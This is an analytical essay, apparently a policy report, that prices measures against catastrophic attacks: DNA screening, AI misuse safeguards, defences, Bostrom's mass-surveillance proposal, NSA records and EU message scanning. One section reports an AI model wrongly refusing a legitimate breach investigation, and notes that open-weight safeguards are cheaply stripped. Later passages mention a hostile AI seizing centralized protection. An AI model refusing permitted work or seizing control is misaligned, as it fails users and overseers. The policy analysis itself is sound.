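Changes in technology may partly offset stricter law. Monrad and colleagues report that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own because there are new ways to assemble genomes, and that AI agents may make many current protocols inadequate without further patches. They remain optimistic about the fixes, but say they would stop prioritizing screening if it were no longer robust. They also found nobody working full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the lab.

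For these reasons the next tenfold cut will probably come from adding checkpoints rather than pushing one towards 99.9 per cent. If every attack has to pass two independent checkpoints, and each stops 90 per cent of attempts, the two together stop 99 per cent. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on other points that an attacker might have to pass, such as contract research organizations, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens.

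### Misuse safeguards on AI models

An AI developer controls a service rather than a material. It can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, run a second program, called a classifier, to block dangerous answers, and check who its customers are. Amodei, whose company Anthropic uses all three methods, says that in some of its models classifiers account for close to 5 per cent of the total cost of inference, which is the computing needed to answer users.

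That is cheap by the standard of the invented example. Removing even 1 per cent of the danger from lone individuals is worth up to $1.2 billion a year, enough to pay for filtering $24 billion worth of inference at 5 per cent of its cost. The 5 per cent excludes the cost of training a model to refuse. Stephen Casper, co-author of an October 2026 paper on AI-enabled terrorism from Harvard's Belfer Center, says in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that the best methods usually take over a million hours of computing on specialized chips. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is more than $3 million, a small sum for a leading developer.

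Mistaken refusals also harm users. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate a breach by an OpenAI agent. Opus refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so the company used an open-weight model instead. Customer checks could reduce this harm, because a developer can relax the filter for customers it knows are security teams. They also improve detection. Casper recommends tracking users who repeatedly ask about biological hazards, since a series of requests can reveal a purpose that no single request does.

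Casper thinks the full set of safeguards makes a closed model, one that people can reach only through its developer, very but not perfectly secure against consistent misuse. But even perfect safeguards remove only the danger that AI adds. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. If AI tripled the danger from lone individuals in the invented example, from 0.00001 to 0.00003 per year, perfect safeguards would cut it threefold, back to 0.00001. Safeguards can deliver a tenfold cut only if AI would otherwise multiply the danger at least tenfold. That is more plausible for today's models than for those of 2025, but nobody has shown it.

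Getting classifiers onto every capable model is a bigger problem than improving how well they detect misuse. Amodei worries that developers face a prisoner's dilemma, because any of them can save money by removing its classifiers, and an attacker needs only one capable model without them. Casper and colleagues expect a large AI-enabled terrorist attack to involve either a poorly protected closed model or an open-weight one. They define a large attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

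Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. Casper says that removing its safeguards or sharpening its harmful abilities costs a few thousand dollars at most, and that Hugging Face hosts about 15,000 models that users have already modified to stop refusing requests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore argues that developers should judge such a model by what a well-resourced user could make it do with further training. By that test, an open-weight model becomes dangerous at a lower level of released capability than a closed one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers also cannot recall an open-weight model. Some users lack the powerful hardware needed to run the largest models themselves, but this is a weak barrier against anyone who can rent computing power.

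A developer's safeguards therefore protect against a new capability only until an open-weight model has it too. Casper estimates the lag at about six months, based on trends in general capabilities. In biology it could be longer or shorter.

Suppose a new closed model makes some attack possible, and vaccines or other defences will make the attack harmless five years later. If the yearly danger is constant until then, and anybody can download a model with the same ability after six months, the developer can prevent at most a tenth of the total danger. With a three-month lag, it could prevent at most a twentieth. Preventing nine-tenths would take a lag of four and a half years. Safeguards on closed models therefore give people time to prepare, and the value of that time depends on how they use it. For example, a developer that discovers a dangerous ability could warn software maintainers or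 vaccine makers months before a model with that ability can be downloaded.

The next cut in risk would have to include the open-weight developers. One option is to remove hazardous biological research from a model's training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper recommends this filtering for closed models but warns of a trade-off, because a model that can help with legitimate virology can probably also help create harmful pathogens.

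### When targeted control is enough

The case for watching everyone turns on whether an attack needs something scarce. Let *s* be the share of the danger that depends on a particular input. The formula becomes

residual = 1 − (*s* × coverage × detection)

If attackers can do without the input in one case out of ten, the share of the danger that depends on it, *s*, is 0.9, and even a perfect control gives only one tenfold cut. Three tenfold cuts require that at least 99.9 per cent of the danger depends on the input and that almost none of it escapes the control. Fissile material comes close to meeting these conditions for nuclear bombs built by private individuals, and only a new discovery in physics would change that.

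In Bostrom's "easy nukes" world every attacker needs glass, metal and a battery, so *s* is 1. But coverage is close to zero, because these things are already in every home. Controlling materials that everyone uses also means monitoring everyone, and records of future sales would help little, because almost every buyer would be innocent and the police could not tell from the records who was not.

Biology falls between the two, and its position is changing. Today much of the relevant DNA comes from companies that a government can identify and inspect. If most laboratories print their own, the input will be less scarce and the control will have to be built into the machines. The Foresight Institute's chapter warns that telling dangerous biotechnology from harmless uses means checking molecular-scale activity in small laboratories with general-purpose equipment, which could require "almost unimaginable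 surveillance levels". This is probably too pessimistic for DNA synthesis, because the machine must receive a sequence before printing it and can check it then.

In *Surveil things, not people* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposes a general rule of monitoring things rather than people. He thinks technology may reach a point where one person could easily destroy the world by freely using their share of humanity's resources, and that society must change significantly to cope. NSTM-6 applies the same idea to benchtop synthesizers, which must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, except for limited offline use under verified conditions. The restriction applies to the machine whoever owns it, and people who never use one don't notice it. Its cost grows with the number of machines, so it stays low as long as few people need them.

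Computers are a harder case. In a comment on Leong's (2020) forum post, *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?*, one reader suggested regulating synthetic biology much as the United States regulates guns, whose dealers must keep sales records for at least 20 years. The commenter did not expect this to work for cyberweapons, because any computer can run one, nearly all computer owners are harmless, and skilled users could remove the monitoring software. Leong replied that limited surveillance works decently for guns but would probably break down once one person could kill tens of thousands or millions. Leong is right that each failure of control matters more as weapons become deadlier, which is a reason to require a lower residual risk. Whether targeted controls can achieve that still depends on the input being controlled.

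### Defences that work against every attacker

A protector can also make attacks less destructive. A vaccine protects people regardless of who released the virus, while screening DNA orders affects only attackers who have to buy DNA. Suppose pathogens account for half the danger from each kind of actor in the invented example, and better defences would prevent 90 per cent of pathogen catastrophes. Total risk would fall from 0.01 to 0.0055 per year, which is worth $6,750 per person per year at $10 million per death prevented. If the same defences worked only against lone individuals, they would be worth $6.75 per person per year.

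Defences also make later cuts cheaper. In this case they reduce the danger from lone individuals with pathogens from 0.000005 to 0.0000005 per year without any further supplier inspections. To reduce it to 0.00000005, screening then has to stop 90 per cent of attempts, rather than the 99 per cent needed without the defences.

Amodei supports work on vaccines, protective equipment, early detection and air purification, but expects only limited results. A pathogen spreads by itself, while a government has to organize detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people, and much of the damage happens before it can respond. He thinks prevention will be the main defence until technology changes this balance.

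His objection is strongest for vaccines designed after an outbreak begins. Air filters and far-UVC lamps, which disinfect air with ultraviolet light, can already be running before anyone detects a pathogen. Their effect also compounds with each round of infection. If each infected person infects three others, one case leads to about 59,000 cases in the tenth round. If cleaner air prevents half of all transmission, the tenth round has about 58 cases. If it prevents 70 per cent, each person infects 0.9 others on average and the outbreak dies out. These defences would work less well in practice, since people also infect each other at close range and in homes without good filters. But even a partial defence could give vaccine makers the time Amodei says they lack.

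Software is easier to defend in one respect, because a maintainer can write a fix once and copy it to millions of machines. Amodei sees at least some hope that software defences will keep pace with AI-led attacks. Casper expects a period of disruption first, because recent models are already far better than people at finding vulnerabilities.

Refuges are sealed, well-supplied places where a group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. They would not save most of the 1.2 billion people who die in the invented example, so they hardly change its residual risk, but they make recovery more likely. The earlier calculation, in which each tenfold cut was worth ten times as much as the one before, applied only to catastrophes that end civilization for good. A refuge that worked would make that calculation less relevant, so the protector could reasonably stop cutting risk sooner.

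Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin makes the best-known case for putting defence first, in a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a hostile AI kills humanity with biological weapons. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) quotes his view that defence should be more about "armor the sheep" and less about "hunt down all the wolves". Buterin argues that universal surveillance needs a single dominant power to run it, which a world of rival states doesn't have. A powerful AI could also take over a centralized system of protection and use it to attack, but it would be much harder to turn filters in a million buildings against the people inside them.

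Kokotajlo, who helped to write *AI 2027*, agrees that defences are preferable where they are feasible, but argues that sometimes they aren't. He gives the example of murder, which societies deal with by hunting murderers because they couldn't feasibly give everyone body armour. He would decide case by case. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky doubts that people will build defences in time even when they could, and points out that Covid-19 did not lead to massive investment in them.

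Nielsen attributes such neglect to safety being largely a public good. People who pay for it also protect others who don't, so markets supply too little. He suggests taxing technologies for the harm they cause, perhaps including an "AI danger tax". If his Friendly World Hypothesis is right, this approach is a sensible basis for policy, since local restrictions and good defences would usually be enough. He sees the friendly and vulnerable worlds as ends of a continuum, and a protector that pays for defences can move along it.

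Bostrom also wants to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, a strategic task he calls difficult but worth attempting. He doesn't think it is enough, though, because some attacks may have no affordable defence. If anyone could build a nuclear bomb from household materials, people would have to live underground or scattered across the countryside, and might well prefer surveillance to either. There are more ways to defend against pathogens, since attackers need specialized supplies and potential victims can have clean air and vaccines.

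## Pricing surveillance of everyone

If an attack needs nothing scarce and no affordable defence exists, a protector has to detect the attacker. Nobody knows in advance who will attack, so Bostrom describes a system that watches everyone. He calls it the High-tech Panopticon, after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a prison in which one guard could see into every cell.

### How the High-tech Panopticon works

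The system has four steps:

1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and with cameras facing in several directions. People may take it off only where other sensors already cover the space, as they would in most buildings and vehicles.
2. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI classifies what the wearer is doing in real time, using hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.
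3. If the AI detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
4. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. The police may arrest a wearer who ignores repeated warnings.

Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of the other ways a government could use such tags. Software would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces until investigators needed them, and both people and programs would monitor the officers. Encrypting messages would not hide them from the system, because the tag would film whatever its wearer typed or read on a screen.

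The system stops an attack only if every step works. If the AI notices 95 per cent of plotters, officers recognize 95 per cent of those, and the police reach 95 per cent of those in time, it stops 86 per cent of attacks, slightly short of the 90 per cent needed for a tenfold cut. To reach 90 per cent, each of the three steps has to be about 96.5 per cent reliable.

Whether that is achievable depends on the weapon. Bostrom asks how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from legal activities. Growing a pathogen might take weeks and require unusual equipment. A bomb that somebody could assemble in a minute from glass, metal and a battery would leave officers almost no time to respond.

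### What $140 per person buys

Bostrom suggests that the system might cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He presents this as a level the cost could fall to, and doesn't estimate what the system would cost today. For 8 billion people it comes to $1.12 trillion a year. That is 0.95 per cent of world output in 2025, which was $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), and 0.89 per cent of the $126.3 trillion the IMF projects for 2026. In 2019, when Bostrom's paper appeared, the share at market exchange rates would have been about 1.2 per cent, so economic growth has since made the claim true. But the burden would be very uneven, since $140 is 14 per cent of the average income in a country where that average is $1,000 a year.

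$140 a year comes to 1.6 cents an hour, which has to cover the tag, data transmission, storage, AI, officers and police. Using human watchers to follow one person around the clock would take more than four full-time staff and cost about $105,000 a year, at an assumed $12 an hour.

AI has removed most of this cost. Suppose a model processes 100 tokens (the units AI developers charge by) for each second of video and sound, at an assumed 10 cents per million tokens. Reviewing a year of one person's life then costs about $315, less than 1/300 of the cost with human watchers. That is still more than twice the whole $140, but the cost falls to about $32 if a simple chip in the tag discards the nine-tenths of footage in which nothing changes.

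Some AI models already have classifiers that automatically review every user, on a smaller scale. These classifiers check conversations for a short list of dangerous subjects, which is much easier than interpreting everything a person does. A protector on this budget would also have to use a cheap model for the first look. If a leading model cost 50 times as much, the protector could run it only on the clips the cheap one flagged, so it wouldn't catch any plotters the cheap one missed.

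Bostrom thinks that at $140 the system would plausibly save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. This is believable in rich countries, some of which spend more than that per person on police alone. It is much less believable in the poorest countries, where governments spend little on these services.

### The price of each life saved

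In the invented example, there is a 0.00001 chance per year that a lone individual kills 1.2 billion people, which is 12,000 expected deaths a year. A system that removes nine-tenths of this risk saves 10,800 lives a year in expectation. At $1.12 trillion a year, it costs about $104 million per life saved, roughly ten times the $10 million that American agencies would pay. The table changes one assumption at a time.

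| Changed assumption | Expected lives saved per year | Price per life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,800 | $104 million |
| Danger from lone individuals is 10⁻⁴ per year | 108,000 | $10.4 million |
| Danger from lone individuals is 10⁻⁶ per year | 1,080 | $1.04 billion |
| Surveillance also stops nine-tenths of the danger from small cells | 108,000 | $10.4 million |
| The catastrophe kills all 8 billion people | 72,000 | $15.6 million |
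| Surveillance stops only half the danger from individuals | 6,000 | $187 million |
| Savings on crime cover half the cost | 10,800 | $52 million |

The size of the danger matters most, because it is the least certain number and the price per life saved is inversely proportional to it. In the earlier case of a published recipe for mass destruction, lone individuals posed a danger of 0.1 per year. The same system would then cost about $10,000 per life saved, which is very cheap. Nobody knows the real danger to within a factor of ten, so a protector can't determine whether the system is worth its price by refining its estimate of what cameras cost.

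The row for small cells shows that the price also depends on what the protector has already done. A neck camera films members of a cell as well as people who work alone. If the protector introduces the tags before dealing with cells, the tags remove ten times as much danger as they would afterwards, and cost about as much per life as American agencies would pay. If the cheaper measures of screening, guarded materials and ordinary police work have already ended the danger from cells, the tags reduce only the danger from lone individuals, at $104 million per life.

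If preventing a death is worth $10 million, removing nine-tenths of the danger from lone individuals is worth at most $13.50 per person per year, or less than 4 cents a day. Even if the tags were free, they would be a bad bargain for anyone willing to pay 4 cents a day to take theirs off, and most people would probably pay much more.

### How many innocent people the system would flag

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something very rare. Let *b* be the share of people who are plotters, *d* the share of plotters whom the system flags, and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of innocent people whom it flags. For each plotter it flags, the number of innocent people it flags is approximately

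*f* / (*b* × *d*)

Bostrom's figure of one person in a million puts the apocalyptic residual at 8,000 people worldwide. If all of them are plotting, a detector that catches every one and has a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent also flags 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for each plotter.

| Plotters | False-positive rate | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
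| 8,000 | 0.1% | 8 million | 1,000 |
| 8,000 | 0.01% | 800,000 | 100 |
| 80 | 0.01% | 800,000 | 10,000 |
| 80 | 0.0001% | 8,000 | 100 |

Bostrom suggests that if easy nukes had ruined a few great cities, there would probably be strong support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, so that ratio is a useful benchmark. With 8,000 plotters, meeting the benchmark requires a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent. If plotters are a hundred times rarer, the rate must fall by the same factor, to 0.0001 per cent.

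His hundred-to-one ratio applies to prison, and being flagged is much less serious. People might tolerate a thousand brief questions over an audio link for every plotter caught. But he sets the ratio in a world where the danger is obvious to everyone. Before any city had fallen, the public would probably accept far fewer mistakes.

There could also be far fewer than 80 plotters. If lone individuals make only one serious attempt per century, checking everyone once a year with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would flag 800 million innocent people in that time. To flag only a hundred, the system could make just one mistake a year worldwide.

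Human review reduces the number of innocent people who face an investigation. If officers dismiss 99 per cent of the 8 million false alarms without dismissing any plotter, 80,000 remain, or ten for each of the 8,000 plotters. Bostrom also suggests that citizens could share the work. The system would send an anonymized clip to 100 randomly chosen people and forward it to the authorities if at least ten of them thought it needed investigating.

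Voting of this kind works very well in theory if viewers judge independently. Suppose an innocent clip looks suspicious to 5 per cent of viewers and a plotter's clip to 20 per cent. The vote then forwards about 3 per cent of the innocent clips and 99.8 per cent of the plotters' clips. But some innocent clips, such as one of a film crew staging a bombing, will look suspicious to almost everyone, and more votes won't clear them. Eight million clips a day would also need 800 million viewings, so everyone on Earth would have to watch one about every ten days.

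### Why daily checks need a lower error rate

All of these rates assume that the system judges each person once, whereas a tag judges its wearer all day, every day. Suppose it has a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging an innocent person on any given day, and its mistakes on different days are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then

1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.31

so about 2.4 billion innocent people would come under suspicion every year. To keep the yearly rate at 0.01 per cent, the daily rate has to be about 1 in 3.65 million. For the case with 80 plotters, it has to be 1 in 365 million.

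In practice, false alarms would not be independent, because a chemistry teacher or a pest controller might set off the alarm every working day while most people never did. This concentration would reduce the number of innocent people affected but make life much worse for those who are. Officers could clear such people once and tell the system to ignore their usual work, but that would exempt people with the skills and materials an attacker needs. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, handled anthrax as part of his job.

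Repeated checks also give the system more chances to detect a real plot. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a detector with a 15 per cent chance of detecting it each day will do so 99 per cent of the time. A protector can therefore set the alarm to go off only on strong evidence, which lowers the false-positive rate. This works for slow plots that leave new clues every day, but not for a weapon that takes an afternoon to build or a plotter who has found out what the system misses.

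The protector can measure the false-positive rate by running the system on ordinary people, but measuring how many plotters it catches is harder. Nobody has recorded a successful plot to destroy civilization, so engineers would have to train and test the AI on staged plots, which would cover only the methods testers have thought of.

### American phone records

The closest precedent in the United States collected much less about each person. After the September 2001 attacks, the National Security Agency (NSA) began storing records of nearly all calls handled by certain American phone companies. The records included the phone numbers, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. Starting in 2006, a secret court authorized the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act.

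An analyst could search the database only for a number that one of 22 designated officials reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. The search returned the numbers in contact with that number, then the numbers in contact with those, and so on, up to three "hops" away. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one search would return about a million numbers.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency with access to classified files, reviewed the programme after Edward Snowden revealed it. Its chairman, David Medine, told Congress that the Board had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States (Medine 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). In seven years it had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning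 an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Otherwise, its value lay mostly in providing extra leads about known suspects, which largely duplicated the FBI's work, and in showing that certain foreign plots had no American connection.

The Board recommended ending the programme and, in the meantime, reducing the hops from three to two, which on the same assumption cuts the reach of a search a hundredfold. Two of the Board's five members disagreed with some of its analysis. The political scientist John Mueller estimated that the programme cost more than $100 million a year (reported in Marshall-Genzer, 2015).

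Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one, in which phone companies kept the records and the NSA obtained only those linked to approved numbers. The NSA still received 434 million records in 2018, covering more than 19 million phone numbers, according to PCLOB. Between 2015 and 2019 the NSA produced 15 intelligence reports from these records, and only two gave the FBI information that it didn't already have. One led the FBI to vet a person and take no further action, and the other led to a foreign intelligence investigation (Setzer 2020, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*). The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019 over compliance problems. In a separate statement, some PCLOB members put its total cost at $100 million or more and judged that it was not worth it, but they thought a better-designed programme, free of some of the law's restrictions,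 might succeed.

These results are fairly strong evidence against collecting everybody's phone records. They are weaker evidence against the Panopticon, because a list of calls reveals far less than a camera. Someone who builds a weapon alone may never phone an accomplice, but could not easily keep the work out of a camera's view. Still, most of what the programmes produced concerned people whom investigators already knew, so collecting more data about everyone may not reveal unknown plotters.

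### Whether counterterrorism spending pays for itself

Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, offer a simple test for any security measure. They calculate how many attacks would have to occur each year, in the absence of all protection, for the measure to be worth its cost:

attacks per year = cost / (loss per attack × share of risk removed)

Annual American spending on domestic counterterrorism rose by about $75 billion in the decade after 2001. This increase is assumed to have removed half of the risk, with older measures and public vigilance removing another 45 per cent. An attack like the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 costs about $500 million, including lost business. The extra spending would break even only if 300 such attacks a year, almost one a day, would occur without any of these measures. For attacks on the scale of September 2001, at $200 billion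 each, the break-even rate is three every four years.

The record suggests far fewer. Mueller and Stewart count 54 cases of Islamist terrorists planning or committing violence in the United States in the twelve years after 2001, with 19 deaths. Officials sometimes reply that they have secretly stopped large plots. Mueller and Stewart doubt this because agencies have usually publicized their successes, and a Washington Post reporter who asked for even general descriptions of secret successes received none.

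The Cato Institute (2022), a libertarian think tank, reaches a similar conclusion with a higher value of life, the roughly $15 million that a study for the Department of Homeland Security recommended for deaths from terrorism. At that value, domestic counterterrorism spending has to prevent about 4,800 deaths a year to break even. Since 2001, Islamist terrorists have killed about five people a year in the United States, and far-right and racist terrorists seven or eight. These deaths occurred despite the spending, so they don't prove that it failed. But to break even, the spending would have to be preventing more than 99.7 per cent of the deaths that terrorists would otherwise cause, which is hard to believe.

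The same test gives a different answer for a catastrophe that kills 1.2 billion people. At $10 million per life, the loss is $12,000 trillion. A system that costs $1.12 trillion a year and removes nine-tenths of the risk pays for itself if, without it, one such catastrophe would happen about every 9,600 years. No one can rule out that rate by counting past attacks. So the studies' finding that governments overspend on ordinary terrorism doesn't establish that preventing a civilization-scale attack would be a waste.

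Mueller and Stewart also give some evidence that later cuts cost more. They argue that the most cost-effective measures usually come first. In a study of shopping centres they cite, the cheapest measure, encouraging people to report suspicious packages, reduced risk by 60 per cent. Searching bags at the entrance was expensive and inconvenient, and reduced it by only 15 per cent. The measures that remain after the cheap ones also tend to bother more people.

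Their figures for the FBI give an estimate of the cost of following up an alarm properly. The bureau pursued more than 5,000 terrorism tips a day and spent close to $3 billion a year on counterterrorism, or about $1,600 per tip. At 5,000 a day, twelve years would bring about 22 million tips, or roughly 400,000 for each of the 54 cases. Both ratios are only rough upper limits, because the budget pays for more than tips and many cases began in other ways.

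False alarms do matter for the Panopticon's budget, however. With a daily false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the system raises 2.9 billion of them a year. If an officer spends ten minutes on each at $12 an hour, review costs about $6 billion, or 0.5 per cent of the $1.12 trillion budget. Investigating each alarm at the FBI's cost per tip would instead cost about $4.8 trillion, more than four times the budget. AI has made initial screening cheap, but people still have to visit homes, interview neighbours and decide whether to make an arrest.

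### Message scanning in Europe

The European Union has argued for years about scanning the content of people's private messages. From 2021, a temporary exemption from EU privacy law let companies such as Microsoft and Meta voluntarily scan these messages for child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) reports that Parliament voted against extending the exemption in March 2026, by 311 to 228 with 92 abstentions. It expired in early April.

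The proposal came back for another reading that summer, according to *The "Chat Control 1.0" saga* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights group that opposes the scanning. Opponents needed 360 votes to reject it and fell short, though they won the vote by 314 to 276. An amendment to restrict scanning to specific suspects also won more votes than it lost, 322 to 255, and failed for the same reason. The new exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

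Negotiations on a permanent law continue, with the next round due on 8 December 2026. Negotiators have provisionally left encrypted messages out of that law too, as *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) explains. They still disagree about whether companies may look for new images and for grooming (adults winning children's trust to abuse them), and whether scanning should require a specific target and a judge's approval. The governments worry that targeting individual users would lead to fewer detections, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*.

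More than 600 researchers from 34 countries signed an open letter against untargeted scanning in December 2026. As TechRadar's *Chat Control* reports, they argue that nobody can yet build a detector for new child sexual abuse images or grooming with an error rate below a few per cent. They also doubt the accuracy of the older method of comparing images with a database of known ones. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images, disagrees. Its technology chief has called objections of this kind "misconceptions", and its head of policy says that restricting detection to suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the abuse.

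The rarer the crime, the more innocent people a detector flags for each offender. Suppose one user in a thousand shares illegal images. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent flags about one innocent person for each offender, which many people would accept. If one user in a million is a plotter, the same detector flags about 1,000 innocent people for each plotter. Support for scanning messages for a common crime therefore doesn't imply support for scanning them for a very rare one.

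Searching for plotters would also be more like detecting grooming, the harder of the two detection tasks, because a program would have to recognize something new rather than compare messages with a database of known plots. With a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, one check of everyone would flag 160 million innocent people, or 20,000 for each of 8,000 plotters. Plotters who read about the law could also switch to an encrypted service, and if half of them did, scanning could stop at most half of the danger. The Panopticon closes that gap by filming the screen, but it invades privacy much more.

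### Watch lists

A protector could require only "individuals of heightened concern" to wear tags, a partial version that Bostrom mentions. At $140 each, tagging 8 million people, or 0.1 per cent of humanity, costs $1.12 billion a year. In the invented example, watching everyone costs about ten times what it is worth, so watching a particular group is worth the money if its members are at least about ten times as dangerous as the average person. Tagging the 8 million therefore breaks even if they account for about 1 per cent of the danger from lone individuals.

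But a system can be good value and still reduce the risk only slightly. If it stops nine-tenths of the attacks by people on the list, a tenfold cut requires the list to include every dangerous person. A list based on motive would miss the unpredictable ones, so it might cheaply remove only 5 or 10 per cent of the danger.

A list based on ability could be much more cost-effective while a technique remains difficult. If only the 179,765 frequent authors in genetics whom Sotos counted could use a particular technique, tagging them all would cost about $25 million a year. A tenfold cut would then cost around $2,300 per life. The system would still treat them all as suspects because of their training, and many might leave the field and stop their work on vaccines. Monitoring the laboratory equipment would be less intrusive and might work as well.

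Being on a list can also have milder consequences. Bostrom considers jailing anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has a more than 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city, which could mean jailing about a hundred innocent people for each plotter. In a footnote he suggests instead barring people under such weak suspicion from the necessary equipment and materials. A wrongly suspected person would then lose only the chance to buy certain chemicals, so a protector could accept many more mistakes. This works only if the weapon needs something that a supplier can refuse to sell.

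### Systems kept on standby

Bostrom also considers building the system in advance but using little of its power until a danger appears, which would address his worry about short warning times. The authorities might manufacture the tags, install the computers and train the officers, but leave the cameras off.

Standby is insurance, so its value depends on the chance of needing it. Suppose that, in addition to the dangers in the invented example, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody publishes an easy recipe. Without surveillance, the recipe has a 0.1 chance of causing a catastrophe before other defences are ready. The expected loss is 120,000 lives a year. If standby costs a fifth as much as full operation, or $224 billion a year, and prevents nine-tenths of this loss, it costs about $2.1 million per life saved. That is well within the $10 million limit, which the always-on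 system far exceeds in the example without the recipe.

The calculation assumes that the protector notices the recipe before anyone uses it. If the first public sign is the attack, cameras that were off will not have helped. It also assumes that a system that has never run at full scale will work within days. Its false-positive rate would be largely unknown, and people would have to start wearing their tags in the middle of a panic. The protector could find some faults by testing the system on volunteers, but volunteers are unlikely to behave like plotters. A standby system also gives any later government a tool it could abuse, and the price has to include that risk.

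### Structured transparency

Under what Bostrom calls structured transparency, a surveillance system reveals only the information a particular decision needs, and it operates only if several independent parties give permission. Airport security does something similar in a simpler way. It scans every bag but opens only the ones that look suspicious, so most passengers keep their belongings private.

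Cryptography can further reduce how much data the police see. Suppose they think that one person committed three crimes in different places, and the phone mast near each scene recorded 10,000 phones. Normally the police would have to read all three lists, which contain up to 30,000 numbers. With a suitable protocol, a computer can compare the lists while they remain encrypted and reveal only the numbers that appear on all three. If the phones at each scene were a random 10,000 out of a million in the region, only about one innocent person's number would appear on all three lists.

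A protector could use the same method to look for dangerous combinations of purchases. One company might know who has bought a certain machine, another who has ordered certain DNA, and a third who has rented an isolated building. Each purchase is innocent by itself, but a combined search could identify the few people who had made all three while keeping the rest of the records hidden. The search would cost far less than filming everyone, and people who never made such purchases would lose almost no privacy, but it would not detect a weapon made from household goods.

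Bostrom sees no fundamental barrier to a system that is both highly effective and fairly resistant to misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to build one. The NSA's phone programme had a crude version of these restrictions, since analysts were allowed to search only for approved numbers. But the rules depended on officials following them, and the NSA kept a readable copy of everything for five years. Medine reported that the Board found no deliberate abuse but did find a series of unintentional violations, which it attributed to the programme's complexity and scale. A cryptographic system could prevent some of these violations by making forbidden searches impossible, but it would be even more complex.

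These restrictions reduce the harm each search does to an innocent person, which could make a given number of false alarms easier to accept, but they don't make the detector more accurate. If it wrongly flags 8 million people, the system will still reveal them to the officers, however well it protects everyone else.

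## Extending the controls to every country

A government can screen DNA orders or film people only where it has authority, so the earlier formula for coverage and detection applies to countries as well as suppliers. If a share *u* of the danger comes from outside the controlled area, and a fraction *k* of the danger inside gets past the controls, it becomes

residual = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *k*

Even perfect controls, with *k* at zero, do not reduce *u*. If 10 per cent of the danger is outside the controls, the protector can make only one tenfold cut, and if 1 per cent is outside, it can make two. If everyone on Earth were equally dangerous, three cuts would require leaving out no more than 8 million people.

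This floor rises if plotters move to places where nobody watches them. The last column below assumes that the controls are perfect but that 5 per cent of the plotters inside the area leave it.

| Share of danger outside | Most tenfold cuts possible | Danger left if 5% of plotters inside leave |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 14.5% |
| 1% | 2 | 6.0% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 5.1% |

When people move this much, shrinking the uncovered share from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent reduces the danger very little, because most of what remains comes from people who have moved to uncovered countries. So leaving one country unwatched can be almost as dangerous as leaving ten.

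The floor doesn't apply to defences such as air filters, so a protector that can't extend its surveillance abroad can still reduce the harm at home.

### Bostrom's case for global governance

Bostrom imagines a biotechnology so powerful that a single malicious use could start a pandemic that kills billions. He argues that it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the means to prevent misuse almost perfectly, through continuous surveillance or otherwise. This includes a state that refuses such controls because it values personal freedom or its constitution protects privacy. He compares such a state, even if it is otherwise well governed, to a failed state that gives pirates and terrorists a safe haven, but says the risk to the rest of the world would be far larger.

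The comparison fairly describes what other countries would suffer. But unlike a failed state, this one has chosen not to control its territory, so other governments can try to persuade its government to do so.

Bostrom also wants global governance because domestic surveillance does nothing to stop a government that gains by striking first. A global institution could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and inspect as intrusively as necessary, or keep its own arsenal to deter anyone from rearming. This is by far the more important reason in the invented example, because states account for 0.009 of the yearly risk and lone individuals for 0.00001.

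The institution would need power only over disputes that could devastate civilization. Bostrom writes that, in theory, one superpower would suffice if it were dominant enough to impose a protective scheme on everyone else in a dire emergency. A world government would therefore not be required, and he concedes that one would be a single point of failure.

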